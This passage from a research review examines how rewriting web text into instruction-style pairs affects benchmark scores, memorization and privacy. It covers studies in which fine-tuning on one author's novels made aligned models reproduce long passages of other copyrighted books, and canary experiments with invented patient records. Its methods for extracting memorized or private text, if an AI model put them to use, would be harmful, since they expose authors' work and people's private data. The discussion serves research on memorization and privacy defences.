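FineInstructions also differs from Instruction Pre-Training and the question-answer part of Nemotron-CC in what comes before each question. The two older methods add the pairs to the end of the source text. If $d$ is that text, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer, training on the answer raises

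$$p_\theta(a \mid d, q),$$

and the model can do well by finding the answer in the text in front of it. A FineInstructions pair stands alone, so training on it raises $p_\theta(a \mid q)$, the probability that matters when a user asks a question without supplying the document. Patel and colleagues give "What club does Helen like?" as an example of an older-style question that makes no sense without its passage. Standalone pairs should therefore do more to make a stored fact easy to elicit, though the comparison below changes too many things at once to isolate this effect.

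### The comparison with equal numbers of tokens

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on each type of data, in two sets of comparisons. One set used the 23-billion-token corpus from Instruction Pre-Training for four passes, and the other used about 300 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC for one pass. Within each set, the training data came from the same source corpus, and every model trained on the same number of tokens.

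The table gives the results on three benchmarks. MixEval combines questions from many standard tests and has a harder version. MT-Bench-101 rates replies to everyday requests on a scale of 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares two replies to the same request, and the last column shows how often the judge chose the FineInstructions model's reply over the reply from the model in that row.

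| Training data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | Wins for FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23-billion-token corpus** | | | | |
| Original text | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8% | 16.7% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 | – |
| **300-billion-token corpus** | | | | |
| Original text | 24.0% | 17.1% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| WRAP-style rephrasing | 22.8% | 18.4% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
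| Nemotron-CC, questions and answers only | 27.1% | 18.9% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC, all prompts | 24.5% | 16.7% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | – |

FineInstructions came first on every measure. On the larger corpus, it also beat the original text on MixEval with a smaller model (31.9% to 18.5% at 300 million parameters) and a larger one (42.6% to 33.0% at 7 billion). Its advantage in reply quality narrowed as model size increased. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the original text scored slightly higher on MT-Bench-101 (4.4 to 4.3) but still lost 59% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 65.1% at the smallest size.

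Patel and colleagues tested all the models straight after pretraining. In practice, a developer would instruction-tune the model trained on original text before deploying it, which might close part of the gap.

### What would happen to the clinic record

If the source pages included Tobias Renwick's clinic record, the harm filter in FineInstructions would not catch it, because the filter checks users' requests before they become templates. A harmless request can also produce a template that becomes harmful when a different page fills the gaps. One template in the paper is a question about how to perform some action on a named service, system or platform. The paper fills it from a programming tutorial, but a page about breaking into a system would fit just as well.

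Patel and colleagues took the source documents from published corpora and describe no further screening for hazardous or private content. They checked the finished pairs only for quality and for overlap with benchmarks. The judge gives its top score to an answer that addresses the request without vague, repetitive or extraneous material. A clear answer to a dangerous question or a clear statement of a patient's diagnosis could meet that standard.

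Renwick's record might match a template such as "What condition does [name of a patient] have?" The pipeline would copy his name into the question and the sentence with his diagnosis into the answer, leaving out the date and the numb feet. The pair would train the model to produce the diagnosis after the name, without the surrounding details that the single-biography models needed.

Several steps might prevent this. There may be no suitable template, or the record may not be similar enough to the template's description. Most excerpts also come from the middle of a page, between 19% and 71% of the way through. The models trained only on the pairs, so anything left out of the pairs is missing from the training data. Patel and colleagues want the pipeline to skip headers and footers because they are mostly noise, and skipping them could also remove phone numbers and email addresses. The pipeline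 might therefore leave fewer private details in the data but make the remaining ones easier to ask for, though nobody has measured either effect.

There is little evidence that the other pipelines screened more strictly. Su and colleagues describe filters for language, duplicates and quality, and they instructed their rewriting model to preserve concrete details such as numbers. For MAmmoTH2, Yue and colleagues describe removing pages that overlapped with their benchmarks. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) are the most explicit. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, they present FinePhrase, an open set of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text, and write that they did not filter for or against any topic, so the range of content stays the same as in the source corpus. Some developers rewrite harmful pages specifically for safety, but these general-purpose pipelines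 have a different aim.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. If roughly a quarter of the responses in a corpus like Cheng and colleagues' are inaccurate, some pairs about real people will presumably be false. A model could then answer a question about someone's health confidently, with information that never appeared in any record.

### Answers copied from the page

Under the 80% rule, a 50-word answer can contain at most about 10 words that are not from the source. Patel and colleagues had good reasons for this rule. Excerpts limit the errors that a rewriting model can introduce, keep human writing in the training data, and cost less to produce than new text. But the model also trains repeatedly on ordinary requests followed by the near-exact wording of web pages.

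Training on FineInstructions could change which prompts lead a model to reproduce memorized text. The usual test for verbatim memorization prompts the model with the opening of a passage. A model trained on FineInstructions may never have seen that opening, because the pipeline replaced it with a request. The model could therefore show no memorization on the test but still recite the passage when someone asks the right question. Ordinary users are more likely to ask a question than to paste in the opening of a document, because they don't have the document.

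The rule also weakens the possible copyright benefit of rewriting, because most of the wording in each answer is still the author's. But splitting a page into separate answers might leave the model able to recite a paragraph but not a chapter, since it no longer learns how one excerpt leads into the next.

Patel and colleagues did not test for copying, so these remain predictions. A suitable test would prompt the models trained on original text and on FineInstructions with both document openings and plain requests, then compare how much source text each model reproduces. Adding a version of FineInstructions with fully reworded answers would separate the effect of the request from the effect of the excerpts.

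### Stored knowledge, answering habits and the format of the test

Higher benchmark scores might mean that a model learned more facts, became better at retrieving them, or learned how to respond to a request. The scores might also be higher only because the training text looked like the test. Which explanation is right matters for the elicitation claim because instruction tuning can teach a model how to respond later. If the rewriting only taught the model how to respond, most of the advantage could disappear by the time the model reaches its users.

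MixEval's components give some indication of what changed. The table covers the 300-billion-token corpus and includes five of the 19 components.

| Component | Number of questions | Original text | Nemotron-CC questions and answers | FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 1,328 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 20.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 681 | 28.0% | 33.5% | 45.2% |
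| DROP (questions about a supplied passage) | 473 | 13.6% | 19.9% | 38.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 202 | 22.8% | 29.7% | 39.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 91 | 20.9% | 40.7% | 49.5% |

TriviaQA is the closest of these to pure recall, since the model has to supply a fact without a passage or a list of options. It makes up a third of MixEval, but scores on it improved by only half a point. DROP and MMLU together account for nearly two thirds of the nine-point overall gain. In DROP, the answer depends on a passage in the prompt, so a model can improve without knowing more about the world. On MMLU, the model trained on original text scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it had trouble with the task itself as well as the subject matter.

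The results for different model sizes support the same conclusion. The FineInstructions model with 300 million parameters scored 31.9% on MixEval, almost as high as the 33.0% scored by the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original text. The smaller model probably stored far fewer facts than the larger one, which is more than 20 times its size, so it was probably much better at using the facts it had.

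The recall results favour FineInstructions more on the smaller corpus, where accuracy on TriviaQA was 3.2% with the original text, 6.7% with Instruction Pre-Training and 13.2% with FineInstructions. Patel and colleagues looked through the models' replies and found that all the methods produced reasonable answers that a judge could grade, so a complete failure to respond does not explain the difference. Rewriting may help recall most when a model has had little training, but the two corpora also differ in quality and in the number of training passes, so the comparison cannot settle this.

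On the larger corpus, using the judging step to filter pairs by quality barely changed the MixEval score, which was 33.0% with the filter and 33.3% without it. But filtering raised the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that FineInstructions won against the original text from 54.9% to 63.6%. The filter seems to have improved how the model answers questions more than its recall of facts.

Patel and colleagues respond to the objection that their comparison favours data formatted like the test. They point out that the competing methods also turn documents into requests and responses, so the gains over those methods must come from more realistic questions, excerpted answers and filtering. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with the question-answer baselines, although those models mostly saw questions that came with a passage. It does not apply to the comparison with original text, which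 has a completely different format.

A test's format can also put FineInstructions models at a disadvantage, because they tend to write long answers and assign low probabilities to short ones. Patel and colleagues therefore avoided tests that compare the probabilities of brief answer options. The same problem could affect a safety evaluation, since a model that assigns a low probability to the single word "diabetes" might still be able to write a sentence containing it.

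Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that pretraining on synthesized pairs helps after instruction tuning. Before tuning, their 500-million-parameter models scored about the same on MMLU with or without the pairs (25.3% and 25.4%). When both models received the same instruction tuning, the one pretrained with the pairs quickly moved ahead, kept improving, and was still ahead at the end. The researchers suggest that the similarity between pretraining and tuning made the transition smoother. The experiment covers only one small model size and one benchmark.

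They also trained a model on original text mixed with the data sets used to build the synthesizer, which gave it practice with tasks but no new pairs about the web texts. Accuracy on an easy set of science questions rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and adding the synthesized pairs raised it to 54.8%. About half of the total gain therefore came from exposure to tasks. But on a test of yes-or-no questions, the mixture without synthesized pairs did much worse than plain text, so that share is not consistent across tests.

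### Comparing formats on the same web pages

Rewriting the same pages in several formats is a better way to isolate the effect of format. Niklaus and colleagues did this and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Half of the training text was original web text, and half was rewritten by the same small model from the same collection of high-quality pages. The average in the table covers 12 benchmarks, including SQuAD, in which the answer is in a supplied passage. Higher scores are better, and the first row shows a model trained entirely on the original pages.

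| Form of the rewritten half | Average | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all original text) | 11.8 | 34.5 | 11.6 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.1 | 42.9 | 11.8 |
| List of key facts | 13.1 | 39.9 | 11.5 |
| Nemotron-CC's questions and answers | 14.6 | 51.7 | 12.0 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.5 | 50.2 | 13.5 |
| Tutorial | 14.3 | 45.5 | 14.4 |
| Table with one question | 14.8 | 47.4 | 15.5 |
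| Mathematics problem with solution | 15.3 | 53.8 | 14.5 |

Nemotron-CC's question-answer format scored almost nine points higher than a plain paraphrase on SQuAD, but only about a quarter of a point higher on TriviaQA. Tutorials, which don't need to contain questions, scored higher on TriviaQA than both question-and-answer formats. If instruction formatting were the main reason facts became easier to recall, the question-and-answer formats should have done better than tutorials. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with "benchmark-format alignment", a closer match between the data and the test.

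Rewriting models larger than about 1 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit, so the gains are unlikely to come mainly from extra facts the rewriting model knew. Because a small model is enough, rewriting also takes relatively little computing power. Producing FinePhrase took about 14,700 hours of computing on a single type of graphics processor, so many organizations that have no safety team to inspect this kind of data could still produce it.

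Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested knowledge more directly. They chose 36 recent documents that the models had not seen: computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. A language model rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of Stack Exchange-style questions and answers. The researchers then compared training on these versions with training on repeated or paraphrased originals, using the same number of tokens about each document.

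In the setup closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents before training on them. Training on the originals raised this to 37.2%, adding paraphrases raised it to 37.5%, and also adding the three rewritten versions raised it to 40.3%. Training on the rewritten versions alone gave the highest score, 42.3%. These gains are modest, but they concern facts from specific documents, so they are better evidence of learning than gains on a general benchmark would be.

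Lee and colleagues compared the three styles separately and found that they performed about equally well. The benefit seems to come from explaining the material in a new way, and questions and answers are one way to do that. Larger models gained more than models with 1 billion parameters, which gained little. Most format experiments use small models, so their results may understate what rewriting does to a large commercial model.

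The model trained only on rewritten versions was also the worst of the four at completing sentences close to the original wording. It assigned lower probabilities to the missing words than the model trained on the originals, though it did better on the multiple-choice questions. A test of copying and a test of factual knowledge could therefore rank these two models differently. A model trained on FineInstructions might do well on both tests, because the dataset combines direct requests with excerpted answers, but no one has tested this.

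Other studies find that format has effects a single benchmark score would hide. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses both rephrasing and reformatting into structured text. Removing the reformatting lowered world knowledge scores by 4.6%, while removing the rephrasing mainly hurt language understanding. This is some evidence that structure helps with facts in a way that new wording alone does not. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), however, reports that models were worse at predicting general text when lists of frequently asked questions were the only rewritten style than when the other styles were used without them. Tables and tutorials had a slight effect in the opposite direction. Patel and colleagues likewise concede that a model trained on original text would probably beat theirs at predicting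 ordinary documents.

### Learning to retrieve facts from other facts

Question formatting can determine which requests successfully retrieve a fact, even if it adds little to what a model stores. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these effects by teaching the format and the facts at different times. They first trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. The first copy's training data contained only statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the second's presented the same facts in five forms, including questions, commands and a short dialogue. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

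Both models completed the new statements correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first model never answered correctly, while the second did 97.7% of the time. Training the first model four times as long on the new facts did not help. It had stored the capitals but could not produce them in response to that prompt.

The earlier facts did not have to be true. When Jang and colleagues paired the first set of countries with the wrong capitals, using a short label-and-answer form, the model later answered 68% of prompts about the new capitals correctly, averaged over two unfamiliar forms. The model trained only on statements answered 1% correctly. When the earlier training used currencies instead of capitals, accuracy was 94%. The earlier training contained no information about the new capitals, so it must have taught the model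 something about responding to requests.

This is directly relevant to mixtures like the one Niklaus and colleagues used, in which half of the text is rewritten. As with the celebrity biographies, the rewritten half could make Renwick's diagnosis retrievable even if his record appeared only in the original half, so screening only the finished pairs would not prevent this.

But the transfer was far from universal. Accuracy reached only 16.5% for the prompt "X's capital is" and 22.7% for "X capital:", which share no pair of adjacent tokens with the forms used in the early training. Retrieval depended heavily on the last few words before the answer. The results also come from small models that had learned uniform, invented facts almost perfectly, whereas a model may be trained on a leaked record only once and never store it.

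## Memorized books before and after instruction tuning

It is still unknown whether FineInstructions makes a model more likely to recite its sources, but researchers have studied the related question of whether instruction tuning removes memorized books from a base model or only changes when their text appears. If later training only hides the text, a developer has to keep it hidden through every further round of fine-tuning and against every wording of a request.

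These studies vary the training after pretraining or the tester's request, but not the format of the books in the pretraining data. They show how well gating works on text that the models presumably learned as ordinary prose, a baseline for judging instruction-formatted text.

### Llama 3.1 before and after tuning

*Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each test gave the model a passage and compared its continuation with the book's. The score was the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either one. It runs from 0, for no tokens in common, to 1, for the same set of tokens.

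The base model's median score was above 0.4 for five of the books, including a perfect score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It was below 0.2 for the other four, which the model may never have seen. Project Gutenberg added two of those four after the cutoff date for Llama's training data, and the remaining two are obscure, with only two ratings between them on Goodreads, a book-review site.

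The instruction-tuned version scored close to noise on all nine books. Ma and colleagues then gave it a small amount of extra training in reciting passages from other books. Scores rose noticeably for the five books that the base model could continue, and *Alice* reached about 0.9. The other four did not improve, because the base model had memorized little or nothing of them.

The extra training included no text from the nine books, so it could not have supplied their wording. It also did little to raise the base model's scores, which should have risen if the training had taught a general skill at reciting text. Ma and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has little effect on what it has memorized. But the recovered scores were still lower than the base model's, perhaps because some of the wording had been lost or because the extra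 training was too brief to bring it all back.

The researchers also measured how much the extra training changed the model's parameters. Only about 0.15% changed by more than their original size, mostly in the early layers. This fits the idea that instruction tuning had only superficially blocked the model from reproducing the memorized text. But the training used LoRA, which limits the kinds of changes fine-tuning can make, so the small change is weaker evidence than the scores.

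The experiment doesn't show which part of Meta's tuning suppressed recitation of the books. Meta trained Llama's instruction-tuned models to hold conversations and also gave them some training against verbatim copying. An assistant might also fail to recite because it has learned to respond to a pasted passage instead of continuing it.

### Training on one novelist and testing on others

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied commercial models and copyrighted books, using a test set of 81 books by 47 authors. They gave each model a summary of an excerpt and asked for a full version in the author's style. Their main measure, book memorization coverage, is the share of a book's words that are part of a run of at least five consecutive words matching any of the model's outputs. It excludes phrases that also appear in the summary.

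OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its ordinary aligned form, followed the plots but rarely matched the authors' wording. Its coverage averaged 7.4%, and no verbatim passage was longer than 26 words.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into the text of real books, always excluding the test book from the training data. When the training and test books were by the same author, coverage averaged 35.2%. When the models were trained only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested on 51 books by 32 other authors, coverage averaged 48.5%, and the longest verbatim passage exceeded 460 words. Results were similar for five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors.

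Training on a different author probably worked better because the second set of test books contained more bestsellers, such as *The Hunger Games*. Coverage rose with the number of Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70). Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 in a larger test of 32 books. Popular books probably appear many times in training data, in full or in quotation, so they are a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a document that leaked onto the web once.

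The study could not compare the aligned GPT-4o with its base model, but Meta has released both versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%. The instruction-tuned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

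An instruction-tuned model can therefore still respond to a request by reproducing text that it presumably learned as prose. Content doesn't need to be in instruction format to resist gating, so these results don't by themselves support the gating claim.

### The synthetic-story control

The fine-tuning task might explain these results. Practice in expanding summaries could make a model more likely to write long passages in an author's style, and it might then reproduce memorized text whatever text was used for fine-tuning. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept the task but changed the text. They trained one set of models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and another on 5,736 short stories written by a language model, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training. They then tested both sets of models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

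Training on Woolf brought out about as much of Atwood's novel as training on Murakami had, while training on the synthetic stories brought out far less. In a critique of the study, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) cites figures showing that GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest verbatim passage stayed at 18 words.

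All of these models were fine-tuned on the same kind of request and response, so the task format cannot explain why their results differ. The clearest difference between the fine-tuning texts is that Woolf's and Murakami's books were almost certainly in the pretraining data, whereas the synthetic stories probably were not. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning a model on text from its pretraining data restores access to other text it memorized during pretraining. On this account, training a model to produce passages from Woolf makes it easier for the model to reproduce passages from Atwood, even though the fine-tuning data contains nothing by Atwood.

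Fine-tuning on Woolf's novels and on the synthetic stories is benign in both cases, but only the novels led GPT-4o to reproduce long memorized passages. Whether benign fine-tuning weakens a gate may depend on how closely the training data resembles the text behind the gate, as well as on the task.

Cooper suggests that real novels instead teach a model to turn a summary into more book-like wording, which would produce more short matches even without memorization. The synthetic stories differ from Woolf's novels in style, quality, and overlap with pretraining data, so the control does not fully separate the two explanations. Fine-tuning on newly written, unpublished novels would be a better test, because they could match Woolf's in quality without having been in the pretraining data.

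The control was also less clear-cut for the other two models. After training on the synthetic stories, Gemini produced a verbatim passage of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90, so training on the task alone may elicit some memorized text. Overlap with pretraining data still seems to be the main cause, because training on real novels led the models to reproduce much more text.

### Short matches and genuine recitation

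Cooper objects mainly to the coverage measure. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorization. Five words in a row can easily match by chance. The summaries also supply the names and events of each excerpt in order, so a capable model might rebuild a short phrase from the book without remembering it. Removing exact five-word overlaps with the summary does not prevent this. The measure also pools about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, which makes chance matches more likely.

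Of the study's 243 book-model pairs, 24 had coverage of 20% to 51% but no verbatim passage longer than 20 words. It is hard to know how much of that coverage reflects memorization.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches occur without memorization. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from that data and on comparable passages outside it. When the target was only 10 tokens long, the model reproduced passages outside its training data about 24% as often as passages in it. They argue that any claim of memorization needs this kind of comparison, because it shows how much a model can reproduce by prediction alone.

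A revised version of Liu and colleagues' paper breaks down the coverage by match length. In the tests after training on Murakami, matches of five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the covered text. Matches of 50 words or more accounted for 5.6%, or roughly 3% of an average book. However, GPT-4o reproduced large parts of a few famous books in matches of at least 50 words, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

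The revised paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book with the text of an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.1%. The aligned GPT-4o's 7.4% may therefore include little or no memorization. But the estimate leaves out matches that a model could produce from the names and events in a summary of the correct book, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain them. Cooper recommends running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ends.

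The dispute is about how much of each book the models can reproduce. Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal text memorized earlier. A verbatim passage of several hundred words is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it could not have come from fine-tuning data that excluded the book. The central finding, that aligned models still hold text they don't normally produce, does not depend on the coverage figures.

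Ma and colleagues also used 30-token continuations, which are shorter than the usual minimum. However, two books added late to Project Gutenberg served as a rough comparison with unseen text, and both scored low in the same test. Two books is a small sample, and they may have appeared elsewhere on the web earlier, but they scored far below *Alice*.

Neither study shows that ordinary users can easily obtain a book this way. Liu and colleagues wrote their summaries from the books themselves, and Cooper points out that a reader would also need the original to pick out the genuine fragments and put them in order. The results are better evidence of what the models have stored than of how easily someone without the text could extract it.

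Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a part of the book that the summary didn't cover. In tests across the models, such passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning. This suggests that a description can bring out text it doesn't summarize. It is also evidence that the model wasn't only rearranging words from the prompt. Famous novels have many reviews and plot summaries online, so pretraining may already have linked descriptions of these books to their text. A private document would usually lack those links unless a rewriting pipeline created them.

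### Requests and openings as tests of memorization

Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues asked in *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA* (2024) whether prompting with the opening of a passage underestimates what instruction-tuned models have memorized. They studied early assistants such as Alpaca and Vicuna, both built on the original Llama. A second language model turned training passages into requests and refined them according to how closely the replies matched the real text, with a penalty for requests that revealed that text.

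The tuned models revealed more memorized text in response to requests than to openings. For Tulu, another of the Llama-based assistants, the average overlap with passages from books was 17.2% with openings and 23.3% with requests. When tested only with openings, the tuned models appeared to reveal less than their base models, but with requests they revealed more than the base models had with openings.

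This result was historically important because it showed that a model could have memorized a text even when the usual test failed to detect it. But Kassem and colleagues warn that it does not mean instruction-tuned models reproduce more training data in general or are more vulnerable. Their method is an auditing tool that needs access to part of the training text and searches for a request that elicits the rest, instead of sampling what users normally ask.

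The study's comparison with unseen books is another reason for caution. The overlap score was 23.3 for books in the training data and 16.7 for books outside it, so much of the score came from ordinary similarity between texts. The study also did not vary how the passages appeared in pretraining. A request may work well on a tuned model because tuning taught it to respond to requests, whatever the format of the pretraining text.

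### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, tried to reduce verbatim copying through preference training. They collected 16,000 web passages that a model could continue almost word for word, and had a larger model paraphrase each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. For an original passage $x$ and its paraphrase $y$, the loss is

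$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ gives the probabilities before this training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the paraphrase more likely relative to the original than it was at the start.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3, an instruction-tuned model built on it. A passage counts as copied if the model's continuation overlaps with more than half of the real text. The last column applies a similar test to requested quotations from public-domain books and poems. The final two rows are for a single model that Chen and colleagues trained on a mix of paraphrase pairs and general preference data to follow an instruction either allowing or discouraging copying.

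| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Requested quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 33.4% | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Tulu 3 with switchable ParaPO, copying discouraged | 7.6% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Tulu 3 with switchable ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1% | 0.4% | 27.5% |

Ordinary instruction tuning had already removed most of the copying from books but had much less effect on web passages. The two tests used passages of different lengths, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer who checked only books could miss a lot of copying from the web, where rewriting pipelines get most of their text.

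Basic ParaPO eliminated the remaining book copying in this test, but the model also lost most of its ability to quote on request. The switchable version shows that this loss need not be permanent. It recalled 27.5% of the quotations when the instruction allowed copying and 10.5% when it did not. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the model must still have stored some text that it did not reproduce under the stricter instruction. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that ParaPO leaves verbatim memory in place and changes when the model uses it.

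ParaPO generalized beyond the web passages it was trained on. Applied directly to the base model, it reduced book copying from 15.6% to 1.6%. Unlearning methods aimed at the test books reduced book copying to almost nothing but left web copying at about 28%. A useful next test would be to fine-tune a ParaPO model on novels, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and see whether the copying returns. The test would also need larger models, since Chen and colleagues used none above 8 billion parameters and larger models tend to memorize more.

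ParaPO changes the wording of an answer but not its meaning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly address the reproduction of events or characters in new words. If Tobias Renwick's clinic record were among the training passages, a good paraphrase would still include his diagnosis, and the preference training would make that paraphrase more likely relative to the original.

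## Planted personal records: what rewriting keeps

Rewriting that preserves a private detail might still change how easily a model recalls it. Researchers measure this recall by planting records of invented people in the training data.

### Why researchers invent the people

A model that correctly outputs the city where a real person lives may have memorized a document about that person, or it may have guessed correctly, since many people live in a few large cities.

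To tell the two apart, researchers control what the training data contains about each person, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. Researchers add each invented record a known number of times, then compare the model's recall with that of a model trained without the records, or with the same model's recall of similar records they left out at random. A planted item like this is called a canary.

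The comparison matters because models can sometimes guess a planted detail correctly. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted invented biographies and found that models that had never seen them could sometimes give a person's nationality from the name alone.

The prompt also affects the result. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes between completing a detail when given the text that came just before it in training and recalling it when given something associated with the person, such as a name.

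### One hundred patients with invented medicines

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They used the program Synthea to generate 5,000 records of fictional patients, then added 100 canaries. Each canary had the same address, medical problems and existing medicines as one of the ordinary records, but had a new name and ended with a medicine that doesn't exist, such as "Mabsartinib".

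Each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, with 20 canaries at each count. Together the copies made up 2,340 of the 7,340 training records, or almost a third, a far larger share than a leaked record would have in a web corpus.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and the larger gpt-oss-20b, on several versions of the collection:

- the unchanged records
- records in which a privacy filter had replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders
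- paraphrases by a language model with instructions to preserve every medical fact
- "privacy-aware" rewrites, for which the instructions were to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones and leave common clinical information alone

The rewriting model handled each copy separately, so a canary with 64 copies produced 64 rewrites. Two other methods changed the training instead of the records. Goldfish leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss. DP-SGD limits how much any one record can change the parameters and adds random noise.

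The prefix test gave the model the original record up to the invented medicine. The question test asked, for example, "Which medication starting with 'M' was prescribed to Royce851 Keeling91?" (Synthea puts numbers in its names). Both tests scored the perplexity of the medicine's name. For a name with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a prompt $c$, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(s_j \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})\right).$$

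A perplexity of 1 means the model gives each token of the name a probability of 1. If it gives each token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and the model would produce a three-token name about once in eight attempts.

Zhao and colleagues also used the prefix test to rank each planted medicine against 6,300 invented names that were not in the training data. The table shows how often the planted name came first.

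| Training data or method | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the records | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged records | 86% | 73% |
| Identifiers replaced with placeholders | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% |
| Paraphrases by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewrites by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewrites by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
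| DP-SGD | 0% | 0% |

### Removing identifiers and replacing rare details

Replacing identifiers with placeholders gave the medicines almost no protection. In the record of the patient Lenora325 Daugherty83, the filter removed her name, address and social security number but left her date of birth, her medical history and the invented medicine, so the model could learn to produce the medicine after that history. Someone who already knew much of the history could still identify her from it.

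GPT-5.5's ordinary paraphrase kept the patient's name, social security number and medicine. Its privacy-aware rewrite changed her name to Melissa Hart, changed her age, replaced her heart bypass with a less invasive procedure and dropped the medicine. Even so, models trained on privacy-aware rewrites predicted unseen records almost as well as models trained on the originals. DP-SGD gave the strongest protection but made the models substantially worse at predicting unseen records.

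The experiment somewhat favours privacy-aware rewriting, because a medicine that only one patient takes is the kind of detail the instructions target. Renwick's type 2 diabetes is common, so a model following the same instructions would probably keep it. His privacy would then depend on the model changing his name and any other identifying details in every copy.

Occasional failures also matter more for privacy than for general usefulness, because an average over 100 patients can look reassuring while one patient remains exposed. After privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, most of the planted medicines were about as unlikely as if the model had never seen them, but the Qwen model still produced one of the medicines with 16 copies in 0.5% of attempts.

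Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better. Niklaus and colleagues found small rewriting models good enough, but they measured how useful the text was for training. A developer who chose a model on that basis might pick one too weak to detect the details that identify a patient.

It may be possible to catch this before training with little compute. Zhao and colleagues had a language model compare original and rewritten records and score how well the rewrites protected privacy. Across rewriting models from the GPT series, the scores closely tracked the results of the prefix test on the Qwen model (rank correlation 0.89). However, the rewrites that the judge rated as higher quality tended to produce less capable models.

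### When the prefix test and the question test disagree

Of these methods, ordinary paraphrasing is the closest to a general rewriting pipeline. When GPT-5.5 wrote the paraphrases, the share of medicines that the Qwen model ranked first fell from 86% to 12%, even though GPT-5.5 was told to keep every medical fact. But the ranking test prompts the model with the original wording, which a model trained only on paraphrases has never seen. The model may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but not produced it after an unfamiliar prefix.

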